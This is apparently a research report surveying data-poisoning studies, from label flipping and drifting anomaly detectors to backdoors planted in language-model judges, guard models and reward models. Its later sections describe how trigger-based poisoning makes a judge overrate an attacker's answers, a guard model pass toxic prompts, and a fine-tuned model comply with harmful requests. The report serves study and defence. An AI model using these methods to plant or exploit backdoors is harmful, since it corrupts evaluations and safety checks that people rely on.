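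Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, randomly flipped training labels in two sets of small greyscale images, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the clothing of Fashion-MNIST. They trained three kinds of model on 8,000 images from each set and tested them on 2,000 clean ones. With 20% of the labels flipped, the accuracy of a logistic regression on the digits fell from 90.1% to 83.0%. A linear support vector machine (SVM), which fits the boundary with the widest margin between two classes, lost 5 points on the digits and 6 on the clothing. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, never lost more than 0.75 points, or 15 test images. The wrong labels were spread over nine other classes, so even at 20% the correct label remained by far the most common for each kind of image.

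Attackers can do more damage if they choose the records, as Nelson, Barreno and colleagues did in a 2008 attack on SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter that learns how strongly each word indicates spam. They assumed that the attacker could only send mail and that the victim would correctly label it as spam. The attack messages contained whole dictionaries. With 101 of them among 10,000 training messages, or 1%, the filter misclassified so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing from using it.

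The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because it is a share of messages, not words. When attack emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 to 7 times as many words as all the other messages combined, which is more than 85% of the words in the training data.

F-Secure's scenario was fraud detection in an online shop, where customers influence the labels because an order counts as fraudulent if nobody pays for it, and customer service can correct the record later. The experiment itself used only 200 artificial points with two features and two classes. Optimised false points reduced the accuracy of a logistic regression from 91.5% to 53%, little better than guessing, and that of an SVM with a curved boundary from 95% to 81.5%. According to Help Net Security's *How data manipulation could be used to trick fraud detection algorithms*, which describes the same experiment,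 this took 100 false points for each model, or a third of the enlarged dataset. That article gives the logistic regression's final accuracy as 56%. The experiment shows how a boundary moves, but it is weak evidence of how many orders it would take to disable a real shop's detector.

### A shift for one group or one case

Changing a few decisions takes less bad data than damaging the model generally. F-Secure also tried to make the models misclassify a single chosen point, which took 21 false points for the logistic regression and 12 for the SVM. F-Secure calls this a backdoor, but the point carried no trigger, so this report classes it as a targeted attack. The SVM was more resistant to general damage but easier to attack this way. A flexible model can bend its boundary around a few false points and leave its other decisions unchanged, whereas a straight boundary has to move as a whole, which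 changes other decisions too.

Nelson and colleagues tried to make SpamBayes block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. They trained the filter on 5,000 messages and repeated the test with 20 randomly chosen targets. When the attacker guessed each word of the target with a probability of 50% and sent 100 messages, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. With 300 attack messages, guessing only 30% of the words was enough to change the result for 60% of the targets. (The paper gives the 300 messages as 16% of the original training mail, but 300 out of 5,000 is 6%.)

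Overall accuracy barely changes when an attack alters only a few decisions, because it can change by no more than the share of cases whose decisions change. For a single message in a large inbox, that share is close to zero. An operator can see the change only by looking at the affected cases separately.

### Bias against a protected group

The same mechanism can make a model treat people differently by sex, ethnicity or another legally protected characteristic. Researchers usually measure the result in one of two ways. The statistical parity difference is the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. The equalized odds difference is the larger of two such gaps, one among people who deserve a favourable decision and one among people who do not. Both measures range from 0, where there is no gap, to 1, where everyone from one group in the comparison gets a favourable decision and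 no one from the other does.

In *Adversarial Bias* (November 2025), Chan and Tong tested an attack on three public datasets: German credit records, a survey of drug use, and COMPAS, which contains criminal records used to predict reoffending. Gender was one of the models' inputs. The attacker had the training data and added records whose labels matched the person's gender. The attack raised the statistical parity difference of a logistic regression on the credit data by 0.78. Four of the twelve combinations of dataset and model reached an equalized odds difference of 1. Chan and Tong also proved that adding enough records of a certain kind makes a naive Bayes classifier, which treats its inputs as independent within each class, decide by gender alone.

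Chan and Tong's main results come from adding as many poisoned records as there were clean ones, so half of the resulting data was false. Accuracy fell by 4 to 42 percentage points, and by 23.5 points for the logistic regression on the credit data. An operator who tested that model on clean records would be unlikely to release it. These results do not fit the paper's abstract, where Chan and Tong describe the added records as a "small fraction" of the data and say that the attack preserves performance. The earlier attacks they ran for comparison reduced accuracy less but were unreliable, and made some models' decisions fairer.

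The experiment therefore shows that poisoning can produce extreme bias, but not that it can do so unnoticed. A large gap between men and women limits the model's accuracy because it requires different decisions for a large share of all applicants, and many of those decisions will be wrong. Bias against a small part of a protected group, such as newly self-employed women, would reduce accuracy very little, and a lender that compares approval rates only for all men and all women could miss it. Bias that affects only applicants close to the threshold would also reduce accuracy very little, because the model's decisions there are often wrong anyway.

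### Backdoors

In a backdoor attack, the attacker creates a new group of records rather than relying on an existing one. Suppose 50 records in the lender's data share an entry in some field that no other record has, and all 50 are labeled "repaid". In a logistic regression that predicts default, making the entry's weight more negative always reduces the loss on these records, so training keeps lowering the weight until the penalty on large weights or the end of the run stops it. The weight can then outweigh an applicant's low income and high debts.

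Khan and Abusaqer also tested a BadNets backdoor triggered by a white 3 × 3 pixel square. The table compares the results for this backdoor and for random label flips, both at 5%, the lowest rate they tested. The success rate is the share of test images from other classes that the model assigned to the attacker's class when the images carried the square.

| Images | Model | Accuracy, clean data | Accuracy, 5% of labels flipped | Accuracy, 5% backdoor records | Backdoor success rate |
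|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 90.05% | 87.65% | 90.10% | 98.56% |
| MNIST | Linear SVM | 84.00% | 81.25% | 83.30% | 99.61% |
| MNIST | Random forest | 94.75% | 94.20% | 94.80% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Logistic regression | 82.95% | 81.05% | 82.30% | 96.67% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Linear SVM | 76.65% | 71.50% | 76.15% | 99.28% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Random forest | 84.55% | 83.85% | 84.55% | 99.22% |

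At every poisoning rate tested, up to 20%, the backdoor succeeded at least 96.67% of the time and lowered accuracy by at most 3.3 points. The random forest had the highest accuracy on clean data, and flipped labels barely affected it, but it learned the backdoor as thoroughly as the other models did. An operator therefore cannot assume that a model that resists one kind of poisoning will resist another.

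Khan and Abusaqer used a single random seed and a conspicuous trigger, and they altered about 400 of 8,000 images even at their lowest poisoning rate. Their results do not show how few altered images would have been enough, or whether a trigger in a loan application would work as well as one in an image.

### Two figures that need their context

Summaries of this research often give only one statistic from an experiment. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, reports that flipping only 10% of the labels raised losses by more than 130%. This result appears in a discussion that also covers credit scoring and money laundering, so a reader could wrongly assume the losses came from bad loans.

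The survey credits the figure to *Investigating machine learning attacks on financial time series models* (Gallagher, Pitropakis and colleagues, 2022). The model was a small neural network that used 30 days of Google's share price to forecast two weeks ahead and decide whether to buy or sell. The researchers trained it on daily prices from 2006 to 2014 and assessed the financial damage in a trading simulation. That period gives roughly 2,000 training examples, so 10% is about 200 labels. According to Zeng and colleagues, the attack flipped the labels of the examples that had earned the least in a test on past prices, rather than choosing at random. The 130% therefore describes simulated trading losses on one company's shares, caused by an attacker who could read and rewrite the training data, and not losses from loan defaults.

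Zeng and colleagues also report that flipping 5% of the labels in insurance data cut a fraud detector's recall, the share of fraudulent claims it catches, from 88% to 47%. The result comes from *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, in which Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) trained a random forest on 1,000,000 claims. Insurance is closer to the lender's domain, but the evidence is weak. Kure and colleagues describe the attack in one place as flipping 5% of both fraud and non-fraud labels, and in another as flipping 5% of the fraud labels. Their error rates imply that between 2% and 4% of the claims were fraudulent. If they flipped both kinds of label, the data would contain more false fraud labels than true ones. If they flipped only fraud labels, the attack would have changed just 1,000 to 2,000 of the million records, and such a large loss of recall would be very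 surprising.

The results also contradict each other. Kure and colleagues report that accuracy fell to 74.5%, but the recall, precision and false-positive rate they give for the poisoned model imply an accuracy of about 95%. Until someone repeats the experiment, an auditor should not use the 88% and 47% figures to estimate a fraud detector's exposure to poisoning.

### What the attacker has to know

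According to F-Secure, an attacker ideally needs the training set, the type of model, its training settings and its loss function to optimise an attack. Few outsiders would have all of this. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that one well-known method of choosing which labels to flip needs so much information that it is effectively a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model's inner workings. *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) calls label flipping in general "a possibly overly strong threat model" because it assumes that the attacker can change labels in the victim's data.

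Approximate knowledge can be enough for an attack, however. F-Secure notes that attackers can use similar data in place of the real training set, and *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes a 2017 attack that worked on several kinds of linear model without access to their internals. Attackers who know more need to make fewer changes to the data. On the loan data that Gupta and colleagues used, an earlier tool given the model and its loss function needed an average of 42 flips, or 0.4% of the records, in the 60% of cases where it found a solution. Its average success rate after retraining was 46%, about half that of the method that needed thousands of flips.

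The calculation for the lender also depends on assumptions that favor the attacker. He must know the 10% limit, know that the model estimates the newly self-employed separately, and be able to find 101 of their 200 defaults. If he overestimates the limit and stops at 80 flips, the predicted risk is 12% and no decision changes. Even 101 flips may not be enough if the lender randomly sets aside a fifth of its records for testing. The model then learns from about 800 of the group's records, and the share of defaults among them falls below 10% in only slightly more than half of random draws. With 110 flips, the attack would succeed in about 98% of draws.

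Later data can also undo the attack. If the lender adds another 1,000 correctly labelled records from the group, 200 of them defaults, the predicted risk rises to 299/2,000, or about 15%. The next model then refuses the group again unless the attacker adds more false labels. Testing may catch crude attacks, although Zhao and colleagues note that the victim has already paid for the training run by then.

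These obstacles mostly affect outsiders. An employee of the firm that reports loan outcomes can see which borrowers are newly self-employed and which of them defaulted, and may learn the limit from the lender's credit policy. That employee would not need to run an optimisation or know the model's parameters to change 101 labels.

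## How repeated retraining can move a criterion step by step

An employee who can change 101 labels can spread the changes over several retrainings. Suppose the lender retrains every month and rejects any new version that moves a group's predicted risk by more than one percentage point from the previous version. If the employee flips ten labels a month from "defaulted" to "repaid" among the 1,000 records of newly self-employed applicants, the group's predicted risk falls by one point a month, and every version passes the check. After ten months, the predicted risk has fallen from 20% to 10%. In the eleventh month it drops below the lender's limit, and the lender starts accepting the group.

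The check fails because each version that passes becomes the standard for the next one. A comparison with a fixed baseline, such as the last version trained before the first flip, would have shown a two-point change by the second month.

In some systems, the current model also selects the training data for the next version. An attacker can then use each small shift in the decision criterion to get slightly more extreme data accepted.

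### A detector with a moving centre

Anomaly detectors flag cases that differ from past ones. Many protect computer networks, where operators keep retraining them because normal traffic varies with the time of day and the software in use. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) calculates how far an attacker can move the criterion of one of the simplest kinds of detector.

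This detector represents each case as a point, averages past points to find a centre c, and accepts any new case within a fixed distance of the centre, the radius r. Every accepted point x then moves the centre:

c′ = c + (x − c)/n

Here n is the size of the working set, the number of past points that the average represents. The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular case outside the radius. He can send new points but cannot alter old ones, and Kloft and Laskov assume that he always knows the detector's exact state. They proved that his best choice is a point on the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of that case. The distance from c to x is then r, so the centre moves by r/n, which is a thousandth of the radius for a working set of 1,000 points.

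The edge of the accepted region moves with the centre, so the attacker's second point can lie slightly further out than the original detector would have accepted. After i points the centre has moved i/n radii, so with n = 1,000 a shift of three radii takes 3,000 points. The last of these lies almost four radii from the original centre but is still within one radius of the current centre when it arrives.

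If the detector keeps all past points, each new one moves the centre less. With n initial points and a detector of radius r, the i-th attack point moves the centre by r/(n + i), and the total shift after i attack points is at most ln(1 + i/n) radii. A shift of D radii therefore takes at least n(e^D − 1) attack points. With 1,000 initial points, a shift of three radii takes at least 19,086 attack points, and a shift of four radii takes at least about 53,600.

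A detector that drops old points loses this protection. Kloft and Laskov found that the shift grows in proportion to the number of attack points whether the detector drops the oldest point or a random one. In simulations, the same was true when it dropped the point nearest to the new one, which they had hoped would work better because it keeps the working set varied. With high-dimensional data, this rule was even less secure than the simple update above.

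However, a detector that keeps old data adapts more slowly to legitimate changes. The last column of the table shows the same update rules when the average of legitimate data moves to a new position and the detector still accepts all of that data.

| Detector | Attack points needed to move the centre three radii | Honest points needed to follow 90% of a real change |
|---|---|---|
| Working set of 1,000 | 3,000 | about 2,300 |
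| Working set of 10,000 | 30,000 | about 23,000 |
| Keeps everything, starting from 1,000 points | about 19,100 | 9,000 |

Making the working set ten times as large slows the attacker, but it slows the detector's adaptation to legitimate change equally. A detector that keeps every point also adapts more slowly as its data accumulates. Once it holds 10,000 points, it needs another 90,000 to follow 90% of a change. An operator whose cases change quickly therefore needs some protection other than retaining more old data.

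### When most of the data is honest

The figure of 3,000 points assumes that the attacker supplies all the new data. Suppose instead that he supplies a share v, and that the centre has already moved D radii. Each attack point moves it forward by 1/n radii. Honest points still lie, on average, at the original centre, so each one pulls the centre back by D/n. The expected movement per new point is

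[v − (1 − v)D]/n

and it reaches zero when D = v/(1 − v). If the attacker supplies 5% of the data, the expected shift levels off at about 0.053 radii, however long he continues. With a working set of 1,000, it covers 95% of that distance in about 3,150 points. To hold the centre a full radius away from its original position, he would have to supply half the data. The size of the working set does not appear in this limit, so a longer memory only delays the shift.

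This result depends on the detector accepting every honest point. As the centre moves, some honest cases fall outside the radius. If the detector excludes them from its training data, they no longer pull the centre back. The attacker's share of the accepted data then grows, and the centre moves faster.

Kloft and Laskov therefore add a cap on false alarms. If the detector flags more than a share α of honest cases, the operator loads an earlier, safe version and temporarily stops updating. The expected shift then stays below

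(v + α(1 − v)) / ((1 − v)(1 − α))

With v at 5% and α at 0.5%, the limit is 0.058 radii, only slightly higher than before. The operator must be able to estimate the false-alarm rate. Kloft and Laskov suggest doing this by holding new data back, for instance for 24 hours, before the detector learns from it.

They tested these results on 2,950 real web requests recorded at a German research institute and on 20 kinds of attack generated with a network security testing tool. On average, each kind of attack lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the accepted region, much closer to normal traffic than the example of three radii suggests. An attacker who supplied all the new data for a detector with 250 training points had to replace at most 35% of those points, or about 88.

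With mixed traffic and 1,000 training points, the formula put the minimum share of traffic the attacker must supply at between 5.5% and 15.2%, depending on the kind of attack. (The paper's text gives the range as 5% to 20%.) Kloft and Laskov then simulated an attack with a calculated minimum of 15.2%. It failed when the attacker supplied 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%. The simulation closely matched the formula, but it covered only one attack and a small collection of requests.

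An outsider would struggle to supply 5% of the requests to a busy website, but could easily do so on a quiet one. When a model estimates a group's risk separately, what matters is the attacker's share of that group's records. Fifty false records would make up 5% of the lender's records on the newly self-employed.

### Thresholds that move with the data

The radius in Kloft and Laskov's detector stays fixed, but many operators recalculate the threshold at each retraining, so an attacker can move the threshold too. Kirichenko, Karpuk and Marchal tested this in *How to attack distributed machine learning via online training* (2020), using a detector that learned from 247 real computers. Each computer kept 24-hour counts of which programs started which others. A central server added up the counts, scored each pair of programs, and set thresholds at fixed percentiles of the scores. The thresholds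 sorted program launches into categories from 1 (ordinary) to 90 (most suspicious).

The attacker controlled one computer and took part in a single update. In one trial he added 9,047 false launches, about 0.04% of the 22.5 million in the data. As a result, the pair he wanted to hide moved from category 50 to category 30. The average computer reported about 91,000 launches, so the addition did not stand out. Adding so few launches was enough because the thresholds for the most suspicious categories depend on the rarest events, and the data contain very few of these.

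In another trial, 345,466 false launches moved a pair from category 40 to category 10. Kirichenko and colleagues thought an operator monitoring the thresholds would notice this larger change but could mistake the smaller one for drift. They also compared a computer's report with its earlier ones, which often exposed large additions but could miss small ones. Limiting each contributor's share would also help, since the busiest computer supplied a quarter of all launches.

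They did not test what happens if an attacker repeats the smaller change at every update. If the operator compares each set of thresholds only with the previous one, these changes could add up like the lender's monthly label flips.

### Detectors that proved hard to move

*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) reports a more reassuring result for detectors built on autoencoders, which are neural networks that compress a set of readings and then reconstruct them. The detector raises an alarm if the reconstruction differs too much from the actual readings. Kravchik and Shabtai used it to guard industrial equipment and retrained it on new sensor data, leaving out any data that had raised an alarm. The attacker knew the model and the retraining schedule completely, could falsify sensor readings, and could add false data gradually. To succeed, the attacker had to hide a planned attack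 without causing false alarms on clean data.

The data came from a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore. Kravchik and Shabtai chose ten recorded attacks that falsified sensor readings, for example by reporting a low water level so that a tank would overflow. Most of the false readings lay far outside the normal range, so they also tried weaker versions of the attacks. Their two poisoning algorithms could hide only four of the ten, weakened to between about a third and 70% of their original strength.

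These four attacks no longer succeeded when the researchers changed the detector. One of the weakened attacks had needed no poisoning because it was too small to raise an alarm. When the researchers halved the alarm threshold, neither algorithm could hide it. The other three failed once the model included two more related sensors. A false water level is harder to hide if it also has to agree with the inflow, a valve and a pump. Kravchik and Shabtai suggest that these physical relationships protected the model, and that its small number of parameters may have helped, since changing them for one attack also affected its results on clean data.

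This is compatible with what Kloft and Laskov found. Their detector was easy to move when the attacker supplied all the data and nobody checked for false alarms, whereas the attacker targeting the autoencoder had to avoid false alarms from the start. The web attacks were also just outside the accepted region, while most of the water plant attacks were much further from normal. A slow attack is therefore likely to work best on cases already close to the threshold.

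The attack on industrial detectors described in the NIST taxonomy succeeded, and the failure of two attack algorithms on data from one plant does not prove that autoencoders are safe.

### What a model cannot learn from its own data

In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Hu and Duan (2026) asked which attacks a continually retrained model can withstand in principle. Their model learns from one batch of data after another. Training fits each new version to the latest batch but penalises it for moving away from the previous version, a technique called regularisation. They count a defence as successful if the model's error provably falls to zero as the number of batches grows.

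| How many batches the attacker poisons | Size of the change to each batch | Average change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant share | Limited | Not zero | No guarantee |
| A constant share | Grows at least in proportion to the number of batches | Zero or not | No guarantee |
| A fixed number, however long training continues | May grow without limit | Zero or not | Error falls to zero with a check between batches |
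| A constant share | Limited | Zero | Error falls to zero |

Gradual poisoning belongs in the top row because the attacker keeps pushing in the same direction by a limited amount. The proof for this row uses a simple model that estimates a single number. Suppose the true value is 100 and the attacker adds 2 to every batch. Each new estimate is a weighted average of the previous estimate and the latest batch. If the model keeps learning, the estimate settles at 102, whatever its starting value. The operator can set the penalty so high that the estimate hardly moves, but then the model cannot correct a wrong starting value, even when nobody attacks it.

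No penalty solves both problems, because the first poisoned batches look exactly like honest batches from a process whose true value has changed from 100 to 102. To tell them apart, the operator needs information from outside the training data, such as a reference set whose correct decisions the attacker could not influence.

Drift detectors, which raise an alarm when a model's pattern of errors changes, cannot supply that information if the labels are false. In a test reported in *Online AutoML* (Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang, 2026), a drift detector raised 13 alarms on clean data and 13 when 40% of the labels were false. This is weak evidence, because the model's scores suggest that it predicted the most common class in both cases.

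The second row of the table includes very large attacks that average out to zero. Averaging over many batches normally removes random errors, but if their variance grows as fast as the number of batches, the average never becomes accurate.

These results are narrower than the paper's abstract suggests. They apply to regularised models and show that in some cases no guarantee is possible. In the proof, the attacker poisons every batch, so it does not show that every defence must fail if, say, one batch in ten is poisoned.

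For occasional attacks, Hu and Duan propose a check between successive batches. A large change from one version of the model to the next could mean that a poisoned batch damaged a good model or that a clean batch corrected a damaged one. Their check scores the last two updates in a way that cancels out the effect of everything before them. If the score is unusually high, the operator discards both versions and returns to the one before them.

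With K poisoned batches out of T, the expected squared error then stays below a limit proportional to K²/T. Doubling the number of poisoned batches quadruples this limit, and doubling the total number of batches halves it. The proof assumes a linear model, an attacker who changes only labels, and a number of poisoned batches that does not grow as training continues. It also assumes that the true relationship between inputs and labels is the same in every batch. The guarantee therefore does not cover a lender whose applicants' actual risk changes, though such changes are a main reason for retraining.

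Hu and Duan tested the check on two collections of images, each divided into 100 batches, ten of them poisoned. It identified every poisoned batch in both collections, including with a neural network that the proof does not cover. On one collection, it detected the attack even though accuracy barely changed. However, that attack added 10 to every input value of the final linear model, an abrupt change. An attacker who added the same small error to every batch would not cause such a jump.

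The tests also included a method that stores examples from earlier batches and mixes them into later training. It resisted occasional attacks better than plain regularisation because the stored clean examples limited how far the model shifted. When the attacker could poison every batch, too few of the stored examples were clean, and the method performed much worse than the regularised models.

### Movement without an attacker

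A feedback loop can also move a criterion step by step when none of the data is poisoned. Kravchik and Shabtai's detector learned only from cases that raised no alarm, which seems a sensible precaution against poisoning. If the operator also recalculates the threshold, this practice can make a detector stricter each time it retrains.

Suppose the lender uses a detector to send the most unusual 1% of applications to manual review. Each month, the lender trains a new version only on applications that the previous version passed, and sets the threshold so that 1% of those applications would go to review. The applicants do not change, and neither does the detector's ranking of applications from ordinary to unusual.

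The original version passes 99% of all applications. The next version is trained without the most unusual 1% and flags the most unusual 1% of the rest, so it passes 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01%, of all applications. The twelfth version passes 0.99¹², or 88.6%, and the twenty-fourth passes 78.6%. Within two years, the share of applications sent to review has risen from 1% to 21.4%, although every version flagged exactly 1% of its own training data. The lender could prevent this by putting reviewed applications back into the training data when they turn out to be legitimate.

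Loan decisions create another feedback loop, because the lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. For example, suppose a group has 1,000 past loans, of which 80 ended in default. In a recession, the lender makes 1,200 more loans to the group, and 156 of them default. The group's default rate in the data rises from 8% to 10.7% (236 of 2,200), and the lender starts refusing everyone in the group.

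After the recession the group's true risk returns to 8%, but the lender now refuses the loans that would show this. If it retrains on the same records, the predicted risk stays at 10.7%, which is too high even though all the labels are correct. If the lender had made another 1,200 loans to the group and 8% had defaulted, the predicted risk would have fallen to 332/3,400, or 9.8%, and the group would have qualified again.

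This loop also affects how long the damage from poisoning lasts. If false "repaid" labels get a risky group accepted, the new borrowers' defaults can correct the estimate. But if false "defaulted" labels get a reliable group refused, no new repayments from its members enter the data to correct the error.

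## Language models that grade, rank and judge

The lender's decision criterion lies entirely in the model's parameters and threshold. For a judge model, part of the criterion comes from the prompt, the text it receives with each case. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a review of 45 studies, write a judgment as

R = P_θ(X, C)

Here X is the material to be judged, θ is the model's parameters, and C is the context, meaning the rest of the prompt, such as instructions, criteria and worked examples. The parameters stay fixed while the judge is in use, but a change in C can still alter its judgments.

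Suppose an exam board fine-tunes (further trains) a general language model on 50,000 answers that teachers have scored from 0 to 5. The prompt contains a written scoring guide and, for each question, a model answer that a search program retrieves from the board's files. The model's grading criterion then comes from the scored answers, the scoring guide and the retrieved model answer.

| Source of the criterion | Example of a change | Do the parameters change? | What to log |
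|---|---|---|---|
| Training on scored or compared examples | A teacher gives false scores to 500 answers | Yes, at the next training run | The model version and its training data |
| The scoring guide | An editor adds "accept only the textbook's term" | No | The exact text of the guide |
| Retrieved material | Someone replaces the model answer to one question | No | The retrieved text and its version |

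Only false training examples are data poisoning. They have no effect until the board trains the judge on them, but after that, deleting them does not remove their effect. An edited guide takes effect with the next answer the judge grades, and restoring the old text undoes the change at once. A replaced model answer affects only the questions for which the search program retrieves it.

The board should log the model version, grading guide and model answer used for every grade. It can then grade a disputed answer again with the earlier guide or the earlier model answer and see which of them changed the score. It may have to repeat each run several times, because a language model can give the same answer different scores. If the board logs only the model version, an edited guide will look like an unexplained change in the judge.

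### A reworded scoring guide

Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, tested how far changing only the wording of a grading guide can shift a judge's decisions. The judge, the language model Qwen3-14B, chose the better of two responses, and the researchers measured how often it agreed with human annotators. They assumed an editor who can see small samples of labelled cases but cannot access the model's parameters. A program repeatedly rewrote the guide. The researchers kept only versions that did at least as well as the original on a benchmark (a standard test set), then selected the one that did worst on a second set of cases, the target.

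On one pair of datasets about harmlessness, the judge's accuracy on the target fell from 82.6% to 54.7%, close to chance, while its benchmark accuracy rose from 68.6% to 70.6%. The largest fall on helpfulness was from 61.9% to 52.4%, and on the other two pairs of datasets accuracy fell by 4.6 and 7.1 percentage points. In blind comparisons, both human reviewers and language models tended to prefer the new guides to the old ones, so reading them would probably not have exposed the problem. One reworded guide gave more weight to brevity, and the judge then chose a minimal answer to a technical question over a more complete one.

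A majority vote of three judges reduced the largest loss only from 27.9 to 25.7 points. Requiring the guide to pass a second benchmark cut the largest helpfulness loss from 9.5 to 4.3 points but left the largest harmlessness loss unchanged.

An honest editor can cause the same kind of damage on a smaller scale. When Ding and colleagues optimised a guide for the benchmark alone, accuracy fell from 69.8% to 65.1% on one target but rose from 82.6% to 85.0% on another. Operators should therefore test a new guide as they would a new model version, using a reference set drawn from the cases it will be used to judge.

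Al Masoud and colleagues classify these edits, like data poisoning, as a "training-time" attack. That label could mislead an auditor, because the edits don't change the judge's parameters and would leave no trace in its training data. Their review also reports Maloyan and Namiot's finding that attacks on a judge's own instructions succeeded, on average, 15 percentage points more often than instructions hidden in the text to be judged.

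### BadJudge: false examples in a judge's training data

Al Masoud and colleagues describe eight studies of attacks on judge models, but only one, *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), poisons training data. Al Masoud and colleagues included preprints only if an author had more than 5,000 citations, so they may have missed work by less established groups. In *BadJudge*, an attacker who wants a judge to overrate his own language model plants a backdoor in the judge and trains his model to put the backdoor's trigger in every answer. Other models' answers do not contain the trigger, so the judge should score them as before.

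Tong and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B on 100,000 scored answers to judge answers on a scale from 1 to 5. They had it score the attacker's answers to 80 test prompts. The table shows the results for one of three kinds of trigger, at a poisoning rate of 10%. Before the poisoning, none of these answers received the top score.

| Type of access | What the attacker controls | Average score before | Average score after | Answers given the top score |
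|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web poisoning | The content of examples | 1.31 | 2.33 | 1.25% |
| Malicious annotator | Content and scores | 1.35 | 2.96 | 25.0% |
| Full access | Content, scores and the choice of examples | 1.51 | 4.90 | 93.8% |

In the study's best-known result, a poisoning rate of 1%, or about 1,000 examples, raised the attacker's score from 1.4 to 4.6. The judge gave the top score to 81.2% of the attacker's answers. However, this attacker had full access and could choose which examples to alter and what score each received. Tong and colleagues call the situations that would give someone such access impractical, though these situations include internal sabotage and victims downloading poisoned models.

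The evidence for web poisoning is much weaker. The abstract reports a 20% inflation of scores, which corresponds to the table's rise of about one point on a five-point scale with one kind of trigger. With the other two kinds, the attacker's average score fell slightly. Tong and colleagues also simulated web poisoning by altering highly scored examples in the judge's own fine-tuning data, rather than using actual web pages.

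It is also uncertain how easily an operator would notice the backdoor. Tong and colleagues measured the judge's normal behaviour by how often it agreed with another language model, GPT-4o-mini, on clean answers. The unpoisoned judge agreed only 42.5% of the time, so this is a poor standard for detecting damage. At a poisoning rate of 1%, agreement fell by about five percentage points, or four answers out of 80. A second judge, which compared pairs of answers, changed more visibly. With full access and 10% poisoning, it chose the attacker's model over a rival 95% of the time, up from 22.5%, but its agreement on clean answers fell from 78.8% to 53.8%. An operator who repeated the clean-answer test after training would probably have investigated that drop.

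Tong and colleagues also poisoned 10% of the training data for two other kinds of judge. One was a guard model, which decides whether a prompt is safe to pass to another system. After the poisoning, it classified 82.9% of toxic prompts with the trigger as safe, compared with 45.0% before. Its accuracy on clean data stayed at 92.7%. (The abstract gives 89% for the misclassified prompts, and the review by Al Masoud and colleagues repeats that figure.)

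The other judge ranked documents for a search system. It put the poisoned document first for 96.9% of 6,980 queries, compared with 0.7% for a clean version. Rankers like this often select what another model will read. If the exam board used one to find model answers, someone could change the grades by poisoning the ranker, without altering the grading judge, its guide or the files.

As a defence, Tong and colleagues tried model merging, which averages the corresponding parameters of two models fine-tuned from the same original. They merged the judge that scored single answers with the one that compared pairs. Although both carried the backdoor, merging them reduced the share of the attacker's answers that received the top score from 93.8% to zero in the full-access attack. The average score fell from 4.9 to 1.62, close to its level before the poisoning, and agreement on clean answers rose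 from 45.0% to 53.8%. Further training on clean data reduced the share of top scores to 6.25% but left the average score at 2.79.

Merging also removed the malicious annotator's top scores. It did not help against web poisoning, where the average score stayed at about 2.4 and agreement on clean answers fell from 55.0% to 35.0%. These results cover only one kind of trigger and an attacker who had not prepared for merging, so an operator should test a merged judge as it would any other new version.

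### How a reward model passes on its criterion

The judgments so far affect one answer or one ranking at a time. A reward model is a judge that scores outputs while another model is in training, so its criterion can end up in that model's parameters. Developers train it on human preferences. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and the fitting program then chooses the reward r to minimise the average of

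−ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

as Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, set out. Here x is the prompt, y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the rejected one, and σ is the function that the loan model uses to turn a sum into a probability. If someone swaps the preferred and rejected responses, the fitting program learns from that comparison in the wrong direction.

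In the next stage, the model in training produces responses and the reward model scores them. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to maximise

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance measures how much the probabilities of responses have changed, and β sets the penalty for changing them.

For example, suppose annotators compare 1,000 pairs of responses, each containing a cautious response that admits uncertainty and one that sounds certain, and they choose the cautious one 600 times. If the reward model distinguishes the responses only by this trait, its reward for the cautious one will be higher by ln(600/400), or about 0.41. If the starting model produces both kinds equally often and β is 0.1, training that reached the exact optimum would multiply the odds of a cautious response by (600/400)^(1/0.1), or about 58. The model would then be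 cautious 98% of the time.

If someone flips 200 of the 600 labels, the annotators' apparent preference for caution falls from 60% to 40%. The same calculation then gives a model that is cautious only 2% of the time. Optimisation can therefore turn a moderate change in the labels into an almost complete reversal of behaviour. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, so the actual change would be smaller.

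The starting model matters too. A response it produces once in a million times is still extremely rare after its odds are multiplied by 58, so it may never come up during training and be rewarded. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by mathematical analysis. Flipped labels have a predictable effect on a reward model's training, but their effect on the final model is not guaranteed to be predictable, because it also depends on the optimisation method, the penalty and the model itself.

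Sanderson and colleagues tested a backdoor meant to make a language model comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They used four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's comparisons had almost no effect by itself. In a separate test, they poisoned 90 of the 24,500 examples in an earlier fine-tuning stage, or 2% of its refusal examples. This produced the backdoor in over 90% of attempts, but later training with a clean reward model suppressed it almost completely. When they poisoned both stages, the backdoor survived in the larger models.

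This fits the calculation above, since the early poisoning would make the harmful response common enough for the reward model to reinforce. However, Sanderson and colleagues do not make clear which model they used to test reward poisoning alone. They attribute the results to the smallest model, but also describe that model as resistant to both attacks together.

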